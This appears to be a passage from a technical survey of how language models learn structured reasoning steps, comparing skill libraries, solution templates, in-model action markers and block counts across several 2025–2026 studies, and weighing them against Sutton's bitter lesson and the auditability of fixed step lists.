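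To prove that some whole number x satisfies x² = 49, the prover can use a tactic that supplies a number. Supplying 7 leaves the goal 7² = 49, which a calculation confirms. The tactic also accepts 6, but that leaves the false goal 6² = 49. Another tactic introduces an intermediate claim, which can be any statement. Much of the invention in a hard proof is in choosing what to supply to tactics like these.

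TacticZero, a 2021 system for the proof assistant HOL4, learned by reinforcement learning, without human proofs, to pick a goal, a tactic from a fixed list and then the tactic's arguments. Unlike RL of Thoughts, it can return to an earlier set of goals. AlphaProof, a more recent prover from Google DeepMind, has a language model write each Lean tactic in full and searches among the results. It solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

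Polished text can't mislead a proof checker, which removes a major weakness of learned PRMs. But the checker accepts both 6 and 7 in the example above, because it tests only whether a step is legal, not whether it helps. The prover still needs an estimate of progress, such as the value function that the earlier work on Lean recommends.

Operations like Decompose also have open arguments. When the controller chooses to decompose, the reasoner decides which subproblems to create. If the reasoner picks poor ones, adding more operations to the library may not help.

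### A student project with two kinds of step

In *Structured Q&A Reasoning for Language Models*, a report for a Stanford course, Jamwal and Bhat (2026) tested a much simpler structure. Their model alternates between two kinds of step, writing a question and answering it. For a problem about selling eggs, the question might be how many eggs remain, and the answer 16 − 7 = 9. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model with half a billion parameters.

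The model first imitated examples that a stronger model had rewritten in this format. It then trained by reinforcement learning. The reward was a score for the final answer, with small adjustments for format and length, plus λ times a score from a language-model judge, which rated the relevance of each question and the quality of the answer. With the adjustments, a right answer earns at least 0.9 − λ and a wrong one at most 0.1 + λ, so a right answer always earns more if λ is below 0.4. At λ = 0.35, the two limits are 0.55 and 0.45.

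| Training | Countdown accuracy |
|---|---|
| Imitation, free-form | 28.75% |
| Imitation, structured | 30.40% |
| Reinforcement learning, free-form | 48.63% |
| Reinforcement learning, structured, λ = 0 | 59.90% |
| Reinforcement learning, structured, λ = 0.35 | 62.30% |

Most of the gain came from the structure. The structured model led the free-form one by 11.3 points without the judge, and the judge added another 2.4. On GSM8K, the judge added 1.1 points, and there was no free-form model for comparison.

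The Countdown test had only 50 problems, with 16 attempts at each, so the standard error of a score near 60% is between 1.7 and 6.9 points, depending on how often attempts at the same problem agree. The judge's contribution could easily be chance, particularly since each model was trained only once. The structure's lead is harder to attribute to chance, but the rewriting may have changed more than the format. For instance, it required every example to end with a check, which is useful on Countdown.

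### A library that grows during training

A fixed library can't gain a missing operation. In *ARISE* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), the model adds new entries to its library during training. Each entry, called a skill, is a note of at most 220 characters with a key idea, a short method and a way to check the result. The starting skills are general, such as splitting a problem into cases. Later ones are much narrower, such as using Vieta's formulas to evaluate an expression in a polynomial's roots without finding the roots.

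For each question, the model computes the probability of the text of each of ten active skills. If one skill stands out, the system adds it to the prompt, and the model writes eight solutions. A program checks the answers, and GRPO updates the model. The model then summarises one or two successful solutions as a new skill.

Each skill has a utility u, which changes after use:

u ← 0.9u + 0.1R.

The reward R is 2 for a right answer with a skill, 1 for a right answer without one, and 0 for a wrong answer. A skill's utility of 1.2 rises to 1.28 after a right answer and falls to 1.08 after a wrong one. When more than ten skills are active, the one with the lowest utility moves to a reserve of up to 100. A reserve skill can return if its utility exceeds that of the weakest active skill, and the system deletes reserve skills that have low utility and have never been used.

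The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Version | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a library | 54.1 | 46.5 | 23.9 |
| Frozen library | 55.0 | 47.5 | 26.0 |
| Growing library, random choice of skill | 55.1 | 47.8 | 26.3 |
| Growing library, learned choice | 56.4 | 49.1 | 28.0 |

Letting the library grow added 1.4 to 2.0 points over freezing it. The gains may be smaller, because the main results give the full system lower scores of 48.3 on AIME 2025 and 26.8 on Omni-MATH, which would reduce the gain on each to 0.8 points. On AIME 2024, 1.4 points is less than half a problem out of 30. The size of the frozen library is also unclear, since the paper gives the number of starting skills as 24 in one place and five in another.

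The rules for replacing skills may be one reason for the small gain. A new skill starts with a utility of zero, and only active skills can gain more. Once all ten active skills have a utility above zero, a new one ranks last, so the published rules would send it straight to the reserve, where its utility stays at zero, though the actual code may treat new skills differently. Li, Miao and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising after the library had stopped growing, and they credit the later gains to better choices among existing skills.

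A larger active list didn't help either. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 56.4% with ten active skills and 55.3% with 50. The difference is small, but it fits the theoretical point that every extra option adds to the trial and error needed for learning.

A growing library can also take in bad skills. ARISE checks only a solution's final answer before summarising it, so a skill can come from faulty reasoning that happened to reach the right answer. ProcessBench showed that such reasoning is common on olympiad problems, a type of problem ARISE also trains on. A bad skill could spread one solution's mistake to many other problems.

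Utility can also be misleading, because a skill chosen mainly for easy questions will have a high utility even if it does nothing. Li, Miao and colleagues therefore track a second measure, which compares the probability of known correct solutions with and without the skill. They use it to monitor the library, not to decide which skills to keep.

The bonus for using a skill can also discourage correct solutions that don't use one. Suppose that five of eight solutions are right with a skill, two are right without one and one is wrong. The average reward is 1.5, which is more than the two unaided right answers earn, so GRPO makes them less likely. Still, removing the bonus in the tests lowered accuracy by 1.7 to 2.3 points, and the model used skills 31% of the time instead of 73%.

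### Libraries of solution templates

A template describes a whole approach to a problem, so a library of templates can be much larger and more specific than a list of operations. In early 2025, researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model to plan sequences of templates from a library of about 500. They applied reinforcement learning to the sequence of templates instead of the full text of the reasoning. The system solved 91.2% of 500 MATH problems and 56.7% of AIME 2024. A model of the same size that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's free-form reasoning reached 94.3% and 72.6%. The two models were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the templates, but it does show that the higher scores didn't require a large library.

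*TemplateRL* (2026) builds its library of templates by running a tree search on a small set of problems, then uses them to guide a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. People can read and edit the templates, and the system can update them during and after training. An overseer could therefore remove a bad template without retraining the model. However, the library needs a new review after each update, whereas a fixed list needs only one.

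### Operations inside the model

The reasoner can also learn to choose operations itself. In *Satori*, Shen, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave a 7-billion-parameter model three special markers that can open a step. These signal it to continue, to reflect on earlier steps, or to look for a flaw and explore a different solution. The researchers first taught the model the format with about 10,000 examples, then trained it with PPO to use the markers well.

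In part of this training, the model continues from partway through earlier attempts. The system takes one successful and one failed attempt at a problem and removes the last few steps from each. The model can then practise repairing a mistake without solving the whole problem again. This helps with credit assignment because fewer steps separate the repair from the final reward.

Satori averaged 62.6% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 59.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the same base model. Satori reached 64.4% after a second round of training. The two models differ in their whole training process, so the markers may account for only part of the gain.

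In *MetaAct-RL*, Xi, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to use three similar actions: forward reasoning, critique and refinement. They found that a model can learn a list of actions from examples and then largely stop using some of them. The table shows how often models took each action.

| Training | Forward reasoning | Critique | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 65.4% | 31.9% | 2.7% |
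| Then final-answer rewards | 73.4% | 25.4% | 1.2% |
| Full method | 54.0% | 37.2% | 8.8% |

The full method starts about half of the training attempts immediately after a mistake, where critique and refinement are most useful. Its reward also depends on length. A right answer receives a reward of 1 + ℓ and a wrong one −0.5ℓ, where ℓ is the response's length divided by the average for that question, limited to between 0.5 and 1.5. A right answer of average length therefore receives 2, and one half as long receives 1.5.

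MetaCtrl instead rewards shorter correct answers more, because it steers models that overthink, while Xi and colleagues mostly train small Llama models that rarely review their work. Without the upper limit on ℓ, a 1-billion-parameter model filled the whole 1,024-token limit, and its accuracy on MATH fell to 8.5%, compared with 25.0% for the full method.

Averaged over six benchmarks, the full method beat reinforcement learning with only forward reasoning by 8.0 points on the 1-billion-parameter model and 7.2 points on an 8-billion one. Its lead was 4.4 and 2.9 points over a fairer baseline, reinforcement learning in which the model always corrects its first solution. All of these methods used final-answer checks, so learning when to critique didn't require a PRM.

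Some trained models also began to split problems into parts or work through separate cases, although neither was on the list. An external controller can't add operations in this way. If the model chooses its own steps, it can start from a short list and go beyond it, but the list then no longer describes everything the model does.

### Fixing only the number of steps

Zhu, Chen and Mao (2025), in *Think in Blocks*, removed the names of the operations and kept only a count of reasoning blocks, without specifying whether a block should plan, calculate or check. The model reads a problem, predicts how many blocks it needs, and then writes that many. If it predicts zero, it answers directly.

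Training starts with imitation and preference learning, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. Reinforcement learning then rewards right answers and penalises extra blocks, long blocks and a mismatch between the predicted and actual counts. The penalties have no effect while accuracy is below 75%, then grow until it reaches 90%. At 84% accuracy, they are at 60% of full strength. The model therefore learns to get problems right before it learns to use fewer tokens.

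On 1,000 problems, the trained Qwen3-8B model was 85.3% accurate, compared with 85.5% for the original model, and its correct answers were 25% shorter. Zhu and colleagues also forced the trained model to use different numbers of blocks.

| Blocks allowed | Accuracy | Accuracy on the hardest problems | Average length of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model chooses | 85.3% | 74.9% | 5,791 tokens |
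| None | 59.0% | 57.7% | 1,046 |
| At most two | 77.9% | 68.2% | 4,860 |
| At most six | 80.4% | 74.0% | 5,466 |
| At least seven | 80.2% | 77.0% | 7,618 |

Letting the model choose how many blocks to use gave the best overall accuracy, which supports adapting the amount of reasoning to the problem. Requiring at least seven blocks helped on the hardest problems but hurt on easy ones, where the model sometimes found the right answer, kept reasoning and ended with a wrong one.

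Limiting the number of blocks only weakly limits the length of the text, however. The model most often chooses three to five blocks, but a maximum of two shortened correct answers by only 16%, so it must have written much longer blocks.

### No list at all

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without a hand-written library of reasoning steps or a PRM, and it still became a strong reasoner, so a library isn't necessary for strong reasoning. A library might still have been useful, but DeepSeek didn't train a matching model with one to compare.

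General-purpose models also proved open conjectures in mathematics in 2026. A reader can't tell from a finished proof whether the model's training, or the system that ran it, used a list of operations. Unless the developers have published these methods, the proofs aren't evidence about whether such lists help.

### The bitter lesson and its replies

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton, one of the researchers who introduced options, argued against building human knowledge into AI systems. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, he wrote, researchers first improved their programs by adding their own understanding of the problem, but general methods that could use more computation eventually did better. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation.

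A library of reasoning operations looks like another case of built-in human knowledge. Its designers decided that good reasoning consists of decomposing, debating and refining, and the controller can't discover other operations. As training compute grows, a model should be able to learn its own steps, and the library may then limit it. R1-Zero's success and the unlisted actions in MetaAct-RL both fit this prediction.

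The argument doesn't apply to every list, though. The links in a knowledge graph and the rules of a proof assistant define which moves are legal, as the rules of chess do. Even a program that learns chess by playing itself starts with the rules and has to learn which moves are good. "Refine" is different because it reflects someone's opinion about what helps. Sutton favours methods that learn, such as learning to choose among these operations, so his objection is mainly to the hand-written list. ARISE partly answers it by letting the model write new entries, although their format and the rules for keeping them are still hand-written.

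One reply is that the lesson is about the long run, while developers have a limited budget now. A controller like the one in RL of Thoughts is cheap to train, but its extra calls add to the cost of every later question. A developer who expects millions of questions might spend less by training the reasoner.

Another reply is that small models may not discover useful steps from final answers alone. The student project and MetaAct-RL both support this. If the bitter lesson holds here, the benefit of a list should shrink as models grow. MetaAct-RL's lead over plain reinforcement learning fell only from 8.0 points at 1 billion parameters to 7.2 at 8 billion, and two small models can't establish a trend. A proper test would train models of several sizes with and without the list, using equal compute for both versions at each size.

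A fixed list of steps makes a system easier to audit, which is a reason to keep one even if it doesn't improve accuracy. An overseer can read five fixed prompts, forbid one of them or require a check before every final answer. This control is strongest with an external controller, because the surrounding program decides which prompt to send, whereas in Satori the reasoner writes its own markers. In both cases, the reasoner may not do what a step's label says. How much accuracy is worth giving up for this control depends on the use, and none of these trials measured whether a fixed list helped people catch more errors.
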